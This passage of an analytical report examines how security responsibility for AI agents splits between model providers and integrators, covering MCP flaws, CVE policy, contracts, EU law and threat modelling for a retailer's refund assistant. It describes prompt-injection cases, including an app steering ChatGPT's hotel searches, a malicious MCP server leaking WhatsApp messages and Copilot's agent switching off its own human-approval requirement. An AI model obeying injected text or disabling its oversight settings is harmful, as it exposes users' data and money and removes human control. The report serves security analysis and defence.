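Anthropic's position is a reasonable description of what stdio is for. Programming languages also have functions that run whatever command they receive, and if a website passes a visitor's text to one, developers blame the website. LangFlow was responsible for its missing login. In *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026), Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, says the problem looks more like a failure of input checking in applications than a bug in the protocol.

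Flowise is better evidence for OX, because its developers knew about the risk and tried to do what Anthropic expects of them, but their filter still failed. The same case counts against OX's proposal to block risky programs, which doesn't help much if a permitted program can run other commands. The manifest is a stronger idea because it can set the whole command in advance, much as a prepared statement does for a database query, though it would be inconvenient for developers who try out new local servers every day.

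MCP's next major revision, on 28 July 2026, gave developers still more to check. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that the security company Akamai thinks the revision strengthens authentication and removes several old risks but makes developers and operators responsible for more. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, based on two years of building agents with MCP.

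One of the new duties is to check who is requesting stored state, because the protocol no longer keeps track of sessions. A server that holds a shopping basket, for example, gives the client an identifier, which the client sends back with each request. According to the documentation, servers must never treat that identifier as proof of who is asking. If a developer forgets the check, anyone who obtains or guesses an identifier can open a stranger's basket.

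### Which flaws get an identifier

A CVE identifier lets developers, customers and scanning software refer to the same flaw. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* summarises the requirement for getting one as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. OX's list shows that products built on models can qualify. The CVE programme's rules also forbid deciding whether a flaw qualifies by the type of technology alone, so they don't exclude models outright.

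NVIDIA argues that a model should almost never get an identifier. It would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether an identifier would help users fix something specific to that model. NVIDIA answers no to both for jailbreaks and leaks of training data, because every model is open to such attacks and is working as designed when one succeeds. It compares this to SQL injection, where the fault is in the application that passes on a hostile query, not in the database. Its one exception is a model deliberately poisoned during training, since users can identify the bad file and stop using it.

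NVIDIA publishes models and so has an interest in the answer, but the programme's own working group tended to agree. The October minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record a draft playbook that placed most problems in applications of models, not in the models. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a companion catalogue of types of weakness, has an entry for software that fails to neutralise outside text when it builds a prompt. The entry warns that indirect injection and jailbreaks may belong under other entries.

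NVIDIA's rule keeps the catalogue useful for people who install patches, but integrators get no notice of weaknesses that differ between models. For example, GPT-5.1's weakness to forged reasoning is version-specific, and an integrator could respond by upgrading. Under NVIDIA's rule, this weakness would get no identifier, so the integrator would have to learn of it from OpenAI's publications.

Even for applications, whether a flaw is treated as a vulnerability can depend on small details of the design. In July 2025 a researcher reported that attackers could run commands through the MCP configuration file in Cursor, a coding tool. *Cuckoo Attack* (2025) records that this became CVE-2025-54135, with a severity of 8.6 out of 10. When OX raised the same file in 2026, Cursor replied that the behaviour was by design because the user must accept the edit. Windsurf, the only coding tool that OX could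 attack without any action by the user, did receive a CVE identifier. The deciding factor therefore seems to be whether the user must approve the edit, which is a lenient test if users approve edits they haven't read.

A repaired flaw can stay dangerous if there is no public record of it. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reported in October that the coding agent OpenCode had silently fixed a flaw that let attackers run code remotely. Researchers at Pillar Security warned that people on older versions had no way of knowing they were at risk.

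### What happened to Rehberger's reports

Vendors' own reporting channels leave gaps too. OpenAI's bounty programme excludes general jailbreaks, as well as injections that work less than half the time. Of the 264 vendors that Piao and colleagues examined, 29 (including Amazon, Apple and Adobe) added AI flaws to an existing policy without separate guidance on how to test for them. Eight of the 29 didn't clearly distinguish AI flaws from conventional ones.

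Flaws in example code also fall between providers and integrators. Anthropic pays no bounties for flaws in the reference servers it maintains for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The MCP project describes these servers as teaching examples, not finished products, and another version of the MCP policy rules out vulnerability reports on them altogether. The exclusion makes sense for code that nobody should deploy, but the NSA describes developers setting up a trivial server and later reusing it for sensitive data.

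In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, set out to publish one report a day on flaws in AI products. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, summarised the first 15, which covered ten products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's coding agent Jules. All the attacks began with untrusted text reaching a model, but the weaknesses they used were quite ordinary:

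- ChatGPT loaded images only from approved domains, but on one of those domains anyone could rent storage and read the access logs. An attacker could therefore receive private data inside an image's address.
- GitHub Copilot's agent could edit its own settings file and switch off the requirement for human approval.
- Anthropic's file server for MCP checked whether a path began with the name of a permitted folder, which wasn't enough to keep the agent inside that folder.

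Two of the 15 summaries mention a CVE identifier, one for Cursor and one for Copilot. Vendors fixed some of the flaws but left what Willison calls an alarming number unfixed after 90 or 120 days. Rehberger published those anyway so that users could protect themselves. Willison gives no count, but observes that fixing most of them would have made the product much less useful.

That pattern fits the difference between models and libraries. A vendor can correct a path check or remove a domain from a list in one place. But a coding agent that reads strangers' text and has open internet access is vulnerable, and its vendor can't fix that without removing abilities its users want.

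### Whether prompt injection is itself a vulnerability

In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, bug bounty hunter Joseph Thacker concludes that injection is usually only the way an attack is delivered. He estimates that about 95% of the time, the real flaw is what the application lets the model do afterwards. His hypothetical example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. An attacker's message could make it leak the summary by loading an image, sending an email or fetching a web page. Each route has its own fix, such as restricting where images may come from, requiring approval for outgoing mail, or fetching only URLs that the user supplied.

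The distinction affects who gets paid and what gets fixed. Thacker complains that companies close such reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, even though the bugs are separate. He advises researchers to name the specific fault, such as "unauthorized email sending via AI agent". Companies send a report with that title to someone who can change the mail function, but they tend to respond to a report of "prompt injection" by adding another instruction to the model.

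Thacker's 95% is an impression rather than a count, but Rehberger's reports are broadly consistent with it. Thacker makes an exception for applications whose product is the model's judgement. If a model reviews security logs and an attacker writes text into them that makes the model ignore a real threat, no restriction on tools will help, because the harm is the missing alert.

The retailer's assistant has both kinds of flaw. Its look-up returns any customer's order, which is a fault in the application. Its decision whether to accept a complaint as true depends on the complaint's text. For this second flaw, the retailer can only cap the loss and rely on the provider to make the model harder to fool.

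If injection can't be patched, the custom of reporting it privately may also be wrong. In the mbgsec blog post *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, security researcher Michael Bargury argues that blocking one prompt protects nobody, because researchers find another, often on the same day, and that calling the problem "fixed" gives defenders a false sense of safety. He would treat successful injections like malware, which researchers share publicly and quickly instead of reporting each new variant to Microsoft or Apple. He would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which the vendor can correct.

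Bargury is right that buyers need to see what can go wrong with an agent before they choose one. The comparison with malware is weaker in one respect, because defenders usually share only a malware file's hash, and a prompt's hash is nearly useless when changing one word changes the hash. Researchers would have to publish the prompt, and other people could use it immediately. Providers can also use a report to train against a whole type of attack, as OpenAI did with forged reasoning, rather than just block one prompt. A private report can therefore be worth making when it reveals a new type of attack, even if reporting another wording of a known attack isn't.

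### Fixing a default once

Under Thacker's argument, a great many integrators do most of the work. Curran doubts that MCP's stdio problem is a bug in the protocol but still takes it seriously, partly because if Anthropic leaves the design alone, developers must fix the problem at thousands of separate points, and some will get it wrong for years. OX similarly argues that one change in the official SDKs would reach every project that uses them.

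Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, relays researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin's account of another MCP flaw that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, a French government agency and an Indonesian city each fixed separately in their own servers. The flaw, server-side request forgery, lets an outsider make a server send requests to addresses that the outsider can't reach directly. If organisations as well staffed as Google and JPMorgan made this mistake, smaller ones probably have too.

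NVIDIA's comparison with SQL injection also supports this side. SQL injection flaws were in the applications, but developers could fix them reliably because databases offered prepared statements, a safe method built once for everyone. Providers can't yet offer an equivalent for prompts, but they can for stdio because the SDK is ordinary code.

Integrators would still have to check their inputs under a safer default, because a developer could turn on OX's "dangerous mode" setting and forget to do so. But the setting would have made the risk visible to anyone reviewing the code, and applications that always run the same command would not have needed it. Existing applications that build their commands from user input would have stopped working until someone changed them, which is a real drawback, although those applications most need a review. On balance, OX has the better case for changing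 the default, even though Anthropic is right that stdio works as intended.

### Exposure through another company's app

So far each conversation has involved one provider and one integrator. ChatGPT apps, which OpenAI launched in October 2025, put many integrators into the same conversation. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) counted 888 apps in May 2026, up from 122 in December. Each developer runs an MCP server for its app, while OpenAI runs the model and the conversation. The user's messages and the results from every app in the conversation share one context.

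That sharing lets a user combine apps, for example by finding a flight with one and adding it to a calendar with another. But it also lets an app influence requests that the model later sends to other apps. In the researchers' example, a malicious sightseeing app adds an instruction to the conversation that specifies which city to use for hotel searches. When the user later asks for a hotel in Tokyo, the model uses a legitimate booking app to search for hotels in Osaka. In a second version, the model immediately calls the other app's tools with values the attacker chose, without any request from the user. All six ChatGPT models in the study, up to GPT-5.5 Thinking, followed the injected instructions.

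The malicious app doesn't have permission to call the booking app, but the model does, which makes this another case of a confused deputy. The booking company receives a correctly formed request from a genuine user's session and has no sign that anything is wrong. It can't see the rest of the conversation or control which other apps the user has connected.

Wang and colleagues showed that one app can alter or trigger requests to another. They named data theft through the same channel as a possibility but left it to future work. The NSA describes a demonstration outside ChatGPT that did expose data, in which a client was connected to both a trusted MCP server for WhatsApp and a malicious one. The malicious server used its tool description to make the client hand over the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. That server had shown a harmless description at installation and changed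 it after its second use, so a check at installation would have missed the attack.

Suppose the retailer offers its order look-up as a ChatGPT app. When a customer asks about a kettle, the customer's address and order history enter the shared context, and an instruction from another app could get the model to include them in a request to that app's server. Restricting the look-up to the customer's own orders works well against strangers but would not help here, because the look-up request does come from the customer's account.

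OpenAI reviews apps before it lists them, but after the review an app can still fetch the text it sends to the model from its developer's server. The function that apps use to post a message into the conversation also accepts two undocumented settings. One gives the message the priority of a system instruction, and the other hides it from the user. Removing these settings from outside apps' messages would be a simple fix for part of the problem, and Wang and colleagues recommend that OpenAI do so. They found no outside app using the settings and reported them to OpenAI, which had not blocked them when the paper appeared.

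Removing the settings would leave the shared context in place. The researchers would prefer to give each app a separate context and have a mediator pass results between apps. But the results are in ordinary language, so the mediator would also have to be a model, and an attacker could try to mislead it. Only OpenAI could build such a system. In the meantime, the retailer can limit what its app returns. If the look-up returns only a delivery status, no other app can learn the customer's address from it.

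## How contracts, standards and law divide responsibility

Suppose an email with an injected instruction makes the retailer's assistant refund £40 for a kettle that arrived safely. The sender committed fraud and owes the money back, but the retailer may never find the sender, or may decide a legal claim would cost more than £40. Either the retailer or the company that trained the model then has to absorb the loss, and their contract largely settles which one before any other law applies.

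### What providers promise

In their standard terms, providers make fairly firm promises about protecting a customer's data but very few about how the model will behave. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, prompts and outputs are the customer's confidential information, and Anthropic must protect them with at least reasonable care. The outputs come "as is", with no warranty that they are accurate or error-free. The customer must judge whether they suit its purpose and whether a person should review them before using them.

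OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 offered slightly more. OpenAI promised to follow a set of security measures, share independent audit reports on request, and provide a service that matched its documentation "in all material respects". That last promise gave integrators a weak argument about prompt injection. If a model follows instructions in a stranger's email over the retailer's refund rules, it arguably doesn't give developer messages the priority that OpenAI's documentation describes. But OpenAI could reply that an occasional failure isn't material, and the agreement made customers solely responsible for how they used outputs.

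Even a customer that proves a breach can recover only a limited amount. Anthropic caps damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits and lost data. Both limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a similar cap and exclusion, but only the cap applied if OpenAI broke its promise about security measures. A new edition took effect on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that the 12-month cap and the exclusion remain.

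If the retailer pays its provider £500 a month, the cap is £6,000. The cap would not affect a claim for a false refund, which is far smaller. If the assistant leaked the customer list and the leak cost £200,000, the retailer would bear at least £194,000 of that, even if it could prove that the provider was at fault.

### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that other people bring. All the large providers offer one for their models' outputs, but only against intellectual property claims, such as a photographer's complaint that a generated image copies a photograph. The protection is conditional. Microsoft, for example, requires customers to leave its content filters on and adopt a published list of safeguards.

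Within those conditions, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, applies no damages cap to its output indemnity, and Anthropic exempts its own from the 12-month limit. Both are therefore willing to accept some open-ended risk from what their models produce. One likely reason for the difference is that providers have more control over copying. Their training data and filters largely determine whether an output copies someone's work, while the cost of a bad tool call depends on tools they have never seen.

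Customers also indemnify providers. An Anthropic customer must defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to the customer's inputs, which include anything the customer or its users submit. When the retailer's code puts a fraudster's email into a prompt, that email probably counts as the retailer's input. If the email makes the assistant reveal a shopper's address and the shopper sues Anthropic, the retailer might have to pay for Anthropic's defence, except to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's breach of contract or violation of law. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was broader, covering any claim related to an application the customer had built.

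### Clauses about agents

Several companies now have terms specifically for agents, and these place responsibility on the customer.

| Company | What the customer answers for | Which agents the clause covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | All actions and tasks, "solely" | Agents that customers create or run in Google's agent services |
| OpenAI | Actions, shared content and transactions | OpenAI's dots and "related agentic features" |
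| Microsoft | Design, development and use | Any agent built with or for Microsoft's AI services |
| AWS | Transactions, disputes and payments liability, "solely" | Agents that pay through AgentCore Payments |
| Anthropic | All activity under the customer's account | No separate clause for agents in the main terms |

Google Cloud's output indemnity covers only "Generated Output", which includes what the model writes but not the actions an agent takes. Google also makes the customer responsible for deciding which data and systems an agent may access, and for supervising it in production.

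The AWS clause is the closest match to a refund, but only by analogy, because AgentCore Payments connects agents to digital wallets run by other companies, while the retailer's assistant uses the retailer's own payment service. AWS tells customers to test and monitor their agents and to add safeguards, such as human approval, where appropriate. ConductAtlas reports that the feature left preview in September 2026, so these terms now govern a standard product.

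It is less clear how far OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) apply to the retailer. The section on agents starts with OpenAI's own dots, and "related agentic features" may or may not include an agent that someone else builds on the API. This probably matters little, because OpenAI's general agreement already made customers responsible for activity through their applications.

Buying a model through a cloud company may not improve the terms either. AWS sells access to Claude Platform on AWS, but customers who use it must accept Anthropic's commercial terms.

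Under all these contracts, the retailer almost certainly bears the £40 loss. Nobody has sued it over intellectual property, so the indemnities don't apply, and no provider has warranted that the model will refuse false claims. A UK-based retailer that still wanted to pursue Anthropic would have to try to settle informally for 45 days and then go to arbitration in Dublin. These are standard terms, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better ones. Any contract terms also apply only as far as the law allows, which matters most when the injured person never signed them.

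### How shared responsibility works in the cloud

Cloud computing raised a similar question when businesses first moved their systems onto other companies' machines. The industry adopted a shared-responsibility model, in which the cloud company secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers' systems apart, and each customer secures its own data, accounts and settings. The cloud company is responsible if an attacker breaks out of one customer's virtual machine into another's, but the customer is responsible if it leaves a folder of invoices open to the public.

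The division of responsibility depends on the type of service. A business that rents bare machines (infrastructure as a service) has to secure nearly everything it installs on them. One that rents a platform for running its code has less to secure, and one that rents a finished application has less still. Under AWS's customer agreement, customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts, authorised or not, except to the extent that AWS's own breach caused it.

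Manral (2023) extended these three levels to language models in *Generative AI*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The retailer's assistant belongs on the platform level, because the provider hosts a trained model and the retailer calls it. At that level, the provider is responsible for securing the model and its training data, and the integrator is responsible for securing the application. They share control of the prompt, with the provider supplying "some" guardrails and the integrator handling the rest.

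The Alliance has since published a much more detailed matrix that assigns each control to particular parties, and large vendors have their own schemes. Microsoft's has three layers: the AI platform, the application and how people use it. AWS sorts projects into five scopes, from using a public chatbot to training a model from scratch, and the customer takes on more responsibility at each step.

*We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an April 2026 opinion piece in Security Boulevard by someone at a security company, argues that the AI industry still has no accepted way to divide responsibility. The company's researchers had reported flaws in several AI tools over six to eight months, and vendors almost always replied that they were responsible only for the model and that prompt injection was "out of scope". This is one company's account and gives no count of reports, but the replies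 resemble those that OX Security received about MCP.

### Why the cloud division fits models poorly

The schemes differ on where the retailer belongs. Security Boulevard places agents that a business builds on someone else's model at the infrastructure level, where the business carries the most responsibility. Manral reserves that level for companies that train and host a model themselves. A retailer's duties could therefore be quite different depending on which diagram its provider uses.

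The larger difficulty is that the false refund, unlike most cloud failures, can't be traced to a single component. Suppose investigators rerun the incident with a more robust model and the attack fails, which suggests that the provider's model was the cause. They then restore the original model and add a rule to the payment code that blocks refunds on delivered orders. The attack fails again, which suggests that the retailer's design was the cause. Both were causes, because the loss required a model that could be fooled and a tool that would then issue the refund.

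The provider also can't test for this combination in advance. The uneven results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that a model's resistance in one kind of agent is a poor predictor of its resistance in another. A change by the provider can leave the retailer more exposed, even if the retailer's own settings stay the same. A cloud customer, by contrast, can expect a private folder to stay private.

Contracts can hinder customers who have to test a model's security. OpenAI's 2025 agreement prohibited customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", and Microsoft prohibits deliberately evading the restrictions in its built-in instructions. Providers wrote these rules to stop abuse, but a cautious lawyer might read them as covering a retailer that attacks its own assistant to test its defenses. Google Cloud, by contrast, expressly allows customers to benchmark its services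 and publish the results if they include the information others need to repeat the tests and let Google test their public products in return. Providers that make customers responsible for evaluating a model should give them similarly clear permission to attack it in their own applications.

A better division would assign responsibility according to the measures each company can take, not the layer where a failure seems to occur. Only the provider can publish attack success rates for each version, warn of changes and retrain the model, while only the retailer can restrict the refund function. Recent technical standards come closer to this approach.

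### Roles in standards

The European standards body ETSI published *TS 104 223*, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, in April 2025. It grew out of a British government code of practice, and in early 2026 ETSI issued a successor as a full European Standard, *EN 304 223*. Both have 13 principles, which run from design to the disposal of old models and data, and both assign duties to named roles:

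- Developers create or adapt an AI model or system.
- System operators embed or deploy it in their own infrastructure.
- Data custodians control permissions for the data it uses, and the integrity of that data.

The provider is a developer. The retailer is a system operator and a data custodian, and probably a developer too, since it adapts a model into a working assistant. One organisation can hold several roles, so the standard doesn't require every failure to be assigned solely to the provider or the retailer.

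Some of the duties directly address the false refund. Developers and system operators must both ensure that an AI system has only the permissions it needs on other systems, and must assess the risk of granting them. A refund function that pays out on any order would be hard to defend under that rule. Developers who find a threat they can't resolve must tell system operators, so that operators can plan for it. Developers must also treat a major update as a new version and retest its security, and they should help operators prepare for changes, for example by offering versioned access.

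If the retailer had limited the function and the provider had not disclosed a known weakness, the standard would count against the provider. More likely, the provider has published a general warning about injection and the retailer has given the assistant too much authority, so the standard would count against the retailer.

ETSI's requirements are voluntary unless a contract or law adopts them, and they don't determine who owes whom money. But a court or an insurer could use them as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The retailer could also copy the duties on warnings and updates into its contract, if it has enough bargaining power to change a provider's terms.

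NIST started work on agents later. Its AI centre asked companies and researchers for information on securing them in January 2026 and launched an initiative on agent standards in February. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, and plans versions for single agents and for groups of agents. Organisations use that catalogue to secure systems they run themselves, so it will probably guide the retailer more than it places duties on the retailer's provider.

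### The EU's AI Act

The rest of this example assumes that the retailer sells to customers in the EU, so EU law matters to it. The Act's term for integrators is "downstream providers". Since 2 August 2025, companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market have had to give downstream providers documentation that lets them understand a model's capabilities and limitations. For models already on sale by then, companies have until August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines.

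The Act lists the documentation's minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, input and output formats, and the technical means of integrating it. Attack success rates are not on the list. A retailer could argue that weakness to injection is plainly a limitation, which the provider has to describe, but a general caution would probably satisfy the wording. Specific figures for each version would be much more useful.

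Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must also test their models against attack, report serious incidents and keep an adequate level of cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble mentions circumvention of safety measures but explains the cybersecurity duty mainly in terms of theft, leaks and unauthorised access, so the duty is a weak basis for a complaint that someone tricked a single refund assistant.

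The Act has stricter cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These systems must resist attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting their weaknesses, including inputs designed to make a model err. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The postponement hardly affects the retailer, because answering complaints about kettles isn't a high-risk use.

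None of these rules would return the £40. The Act creates no right to compensation, and its fines go to public authorities. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Reporting exploited flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies sell in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability in their product is being actively exploited, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most of the Act's other duties, including secure design and checks on components from other companies, apply from 11 December 2027.

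The retailer probably doesn't have to report the false refund. It runs the assistant on its own systems to answer mail and doesn't sell it to anyone. The Act generally excludes stand-alone online services, though it covers remote processing that a product needs to function, if the manufacturer designed that processing or is responsible for it. A company that sold the same assistant to shops as installable software would be much more likely to have to report.

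Even that company would have to decide whether a successful prompt injection counts as a reportable vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A model's tendency to obey injected text seems to fit, but the reporting rules are written for a discrete flaw that somebody can eventually correct. If every successful injection counted, a large vendor might file reports continually, and the 14-day deadline would never start for a weakness without a fix. The authorities would miss the most common way of attacking these products if none counted. A sensible middle course would be to report each new type of attack, or each fault in a tool's permissions, which would match the distinction that Thacker and Bargury draw for private reports.

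### Product liability

The new Product Liability Directive has the strongest effect on contracts, because companies can't use their terms to escape liability under it. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

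However, the Directive protects only individuals, and only against certain kinds of harm: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. The retailer is a company that has lost money, so it has no claim under it.

Suppose a company sells a household assistant built on a rented model, and a criminal injects a message that makes it delete a family's photographs. Under the Directive, the company is the manufacturer and can be liable for the loss. The criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the company's liability if a defect in the product also contributed. The model's provider may also be liable, because the Directive's definition of a component includes digital services that a product depends on. The family could claim the full amount from either.

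The provider might have a defence, because a component's maker is not liable if the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The provider would blame the seller for giving the assistant permission to delete files, and the seller would blame the model for following a stranger's instructions. Courts will have to decide whether a model that sometimes follows injected text is defective in itself or only when used in a badly designed product. They must consider the safety that people are entitled to expect. Every current model has this weakness, which could help either side. A provider can argue that nobody expects immunity, while a family can reply that ordinary buyers have never heard of prompt injection.

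US state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, aim to prevent catastrophic harm by requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. They give an integrator no claim against its provider over a false refund.

### Who should bear the loss

The retailer can't easily pass the loss to anyone else. If the refund went out on another shopper's order, that shopper did nothing wrong and still deserves a working kettle. The retailer also can't treat the assistant as an independent party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a website chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it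 concerned wrong information rather than an attack, but other courts will probably agree that a business is responsible for its customer-facing software.

There is a good case for leaving the loss with the retailer, which chose to let software pay refunds without review and decides how large those refunds can be. A programmer can add a check in a few hours, whereas no provider can yet guarantee that a model will never follow a false instruction. The risk was also foreseeable, since the NCSC has publicly advised designers to expect confused models. If providers paid for every wrongful refund, some integrators would take less care, and careful integrators would pay for it through higher prices.

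The argument for holding the provider responsible is that it knows how often attacks succeed against each version of its model, and one improvement in training protects every customer. It would be inefficient for thousands of small retailers to each find the same weakness. Under current contracts, a provider loses very little besides its reputation when an attack on its model succeeds. Protecting that reputation gives it some incentive to improve, as the recent fall in attack success rates suggests, but only if customers can compare models, and they often lack comparable figures.

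Other companies may share the blame. If the injected text came from a courier's note, and the courier let anyone edit its notes, the retailer might have a claim under its contract with the courier. If a company sold the retailer a ready-made assistant, that company would be better placed than the retailer to prevent the loss, and the sales contract would matter more than the provider's terms.

For an ordinary false refund, the retailer should pay. The case for moving some of the loss to the provider is much stronger when the provider knew of a specific weakness and didn't disclose it, or changed a pinned model without notice and made it easier to fool. The retailer could then have taken every sensible precaution with the model it tested and still have lost money because of something only the provider knew. Current standard terms make little or no exception for these cases. OpenAI's 2025 agreement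 lifted its liability cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but a retailer would struggle to show that a routine update was either.

The retailer would in any case struggle to prove that a change in the model caused the refund. It would need to rerun the same prompt many times on the old and new versions, and the provider may have retired one of them. Under the new Directive, courts can order companies to disclose evidence to injured people and can presume a defect if the companies refuse, but a business that has lost money can't use these rules. The retailer's best evidence will be its own records, including the full prompt, the model's dated name and the results of its earlier tests.

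## A security analysis worked through for one application

The retailer will usually pay for a false refund, so before launch it needs to know how the assistant could go wrong and how much that would cost. Security engineers begin with threat modelling, a structured search through a design for possible attacks. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) illustrates the need by describing a security company's report of linked flaws in a major retailer's assistant.

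### The assistant as conventional software

STRIDE, a widely used method from Microsoft, is named for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts usually draw a diagram of a system's outside parties, processes, data stores and data flows, then check each element against the threats that apply to it (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*).

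In the retailer's diagram, customers and couriers are outside parties, and the data flows follow the kettle complaint's route from the mailbox to the refund and the reply. Analysts mark a trust boundary wherever data crosses between parties that don't fully trust each other. The main boundaries here are at the mailbox, the field where couriers write delivery notes, and the connections to the provider and the payment service. The first analysis treats the model as an ordinary process that applies the refund rules as written.

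| Threat | Example in the assistant | Fix | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger writes as another customer | Require a login before discussing an order | Write from the wrong account |
| Tampering | A courier changes the price in an order record | Let couriers write only to the notes field | Try to change the price as a courier |
| Repudiation | A customer denies receiving a refund | Log each refund with its payment reference | Trace one refund from mail to payment |
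| Information disclosure | The look-up returns a stranger's order | Limit it to the customer's own orders | Request a stranger's order number |
| Denial of service | Someone floods the mailbox | Limit messages per account | Exceed the limit |
| Elevation of privilege | A customer calls the refund function directly | Accept calls only from the application code | Call it from outside |

Each test passes or fails, and a developer can rerun it after every change. The exercise is well worth doing because it finds the over-broad look-up without requiring any knowledge of language models. But it doesn't reveal that a customer can get a refund by writing the right sentence to the assistant.

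Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found a similar gap when they applied three threat-modelling methods to a real business system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. One method, based on STRIDE, missed prompt injection in all four processes examined, even though it had been adapted to AI. The other two methods found it in all four. None of the three covered flaws in outside suppliers' components or "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power than its task needs. The study is weak evidence for ranking the methods, because it covered only one system and the researchers themselves judged which threats matched which category. The shared gap is more worrying for the retailer, because its rented model and its refund function fall into those two categories.

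### The same design without the three assumptions

The diagram stays almost the same in the second analysis, but the application code can no longer trust what the model returns. A tool call may reflect what a customer or courier wanted, so a trust boundary now separates the model from its tools. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) splits tampering into two categories for this reason. An attacker's text crosses one boundary when software builds the prompt and another when it carries out the tool call. The retailer can check the second crossing much more strictly, because a refund call contains only an order number and an amount, while a complaint can contain any text.

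*STRIDE-AI* (2026) redefines the six STRIDE categories. For example, tampering becomes poisoning a model or its training data, and information disclosure becomes recovering training data through repeated questions. Those are mainly the provider's problems. The retailer would probably learn more by keeping the original definitions and asking how text in the prompt could cause each harm. Spoofing then includes a courier's note that reads as if an employee wrote it, and elevation of privilege includes a customer getting the model to call the refund function for them.

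| Step | First analysis | Second analysis | Assumption removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw trust boundaries | Around the retailer's systems | Also between the model and its tools | Commands stay separate from data |
| List threats | The attacker reaches a function directly | The attacker may also reach it through the model | Commands stay separate from data |
| Test | One run passes or fails | Many runs and wordings give a success rate | Behaviour is repeatable |
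| Confirm a fix | The attack stops working | A code check stops it, or a model change makes it rarer | Behaviour is repeatable |
| Assign the work | The retailer's developers | The retailer, the provider or both | Each flaw has an owner who can fix it |
| Schedule retests | After the retailer's own changes | Also after the provider's changes | Each flaw has an owner who can fix it |

*STRIDE-AI* reports a trial on a chatbot that read customers' emails. Testers ran each of 50 attacks three times because the chatbot's outputs vary. An attack that succeeds in 10% of runs would have a 73% chance of failing all three times, and the testers would then miss it.

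Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* contrasts traditional threat modelling, in which engineers assume they can remove a risk completely, with AI threat modelling, in which they expect some risk to remain. This overstates how completely risks can be removed from conventional software, but it fairly describes what changes for the retailer. The retailer will never be able to remove an entry such as "customer talks the model into a refund" from its list, so it has to decide how much of that risk to accept.

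### Putting a price on the refund threat

Suppose the retailer receives 200 hostile mails a month, each has a 2% chance of producing a false refund, and each false refund costs £40. The expected monthly loss is

200 × 0.02 × £40 = £160

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a month is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

These numbers are invented, but the success rate is realistic. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. They compiled a list of techniques from successful entries and used it to generate 500 new attacks. Ten (2%) worked against GPT-5.2, and 90 (18%) worked against the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. At the 18% rate, the retailer would expect to lose £1,440 a month.

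The retailer considers three measures:

- It could move to a better model with a success rate of 0.2%, close to OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra.
- It could add a filter that lets through 10% of hostile mails. In the contest, text classifiers missed 32% to 40% of attacks, while a language model acting as a judge missed only 0.6%.
- It could limit automatic refunds to £10 in the payment code and send larger claims to an employee. The calculation assumes that employees reject the false ones and that attackers respond by claiming £10.

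| Measure | Success rate per mail | Expected monthly loss | Chance of at least one success | Loss if all 200 mails succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
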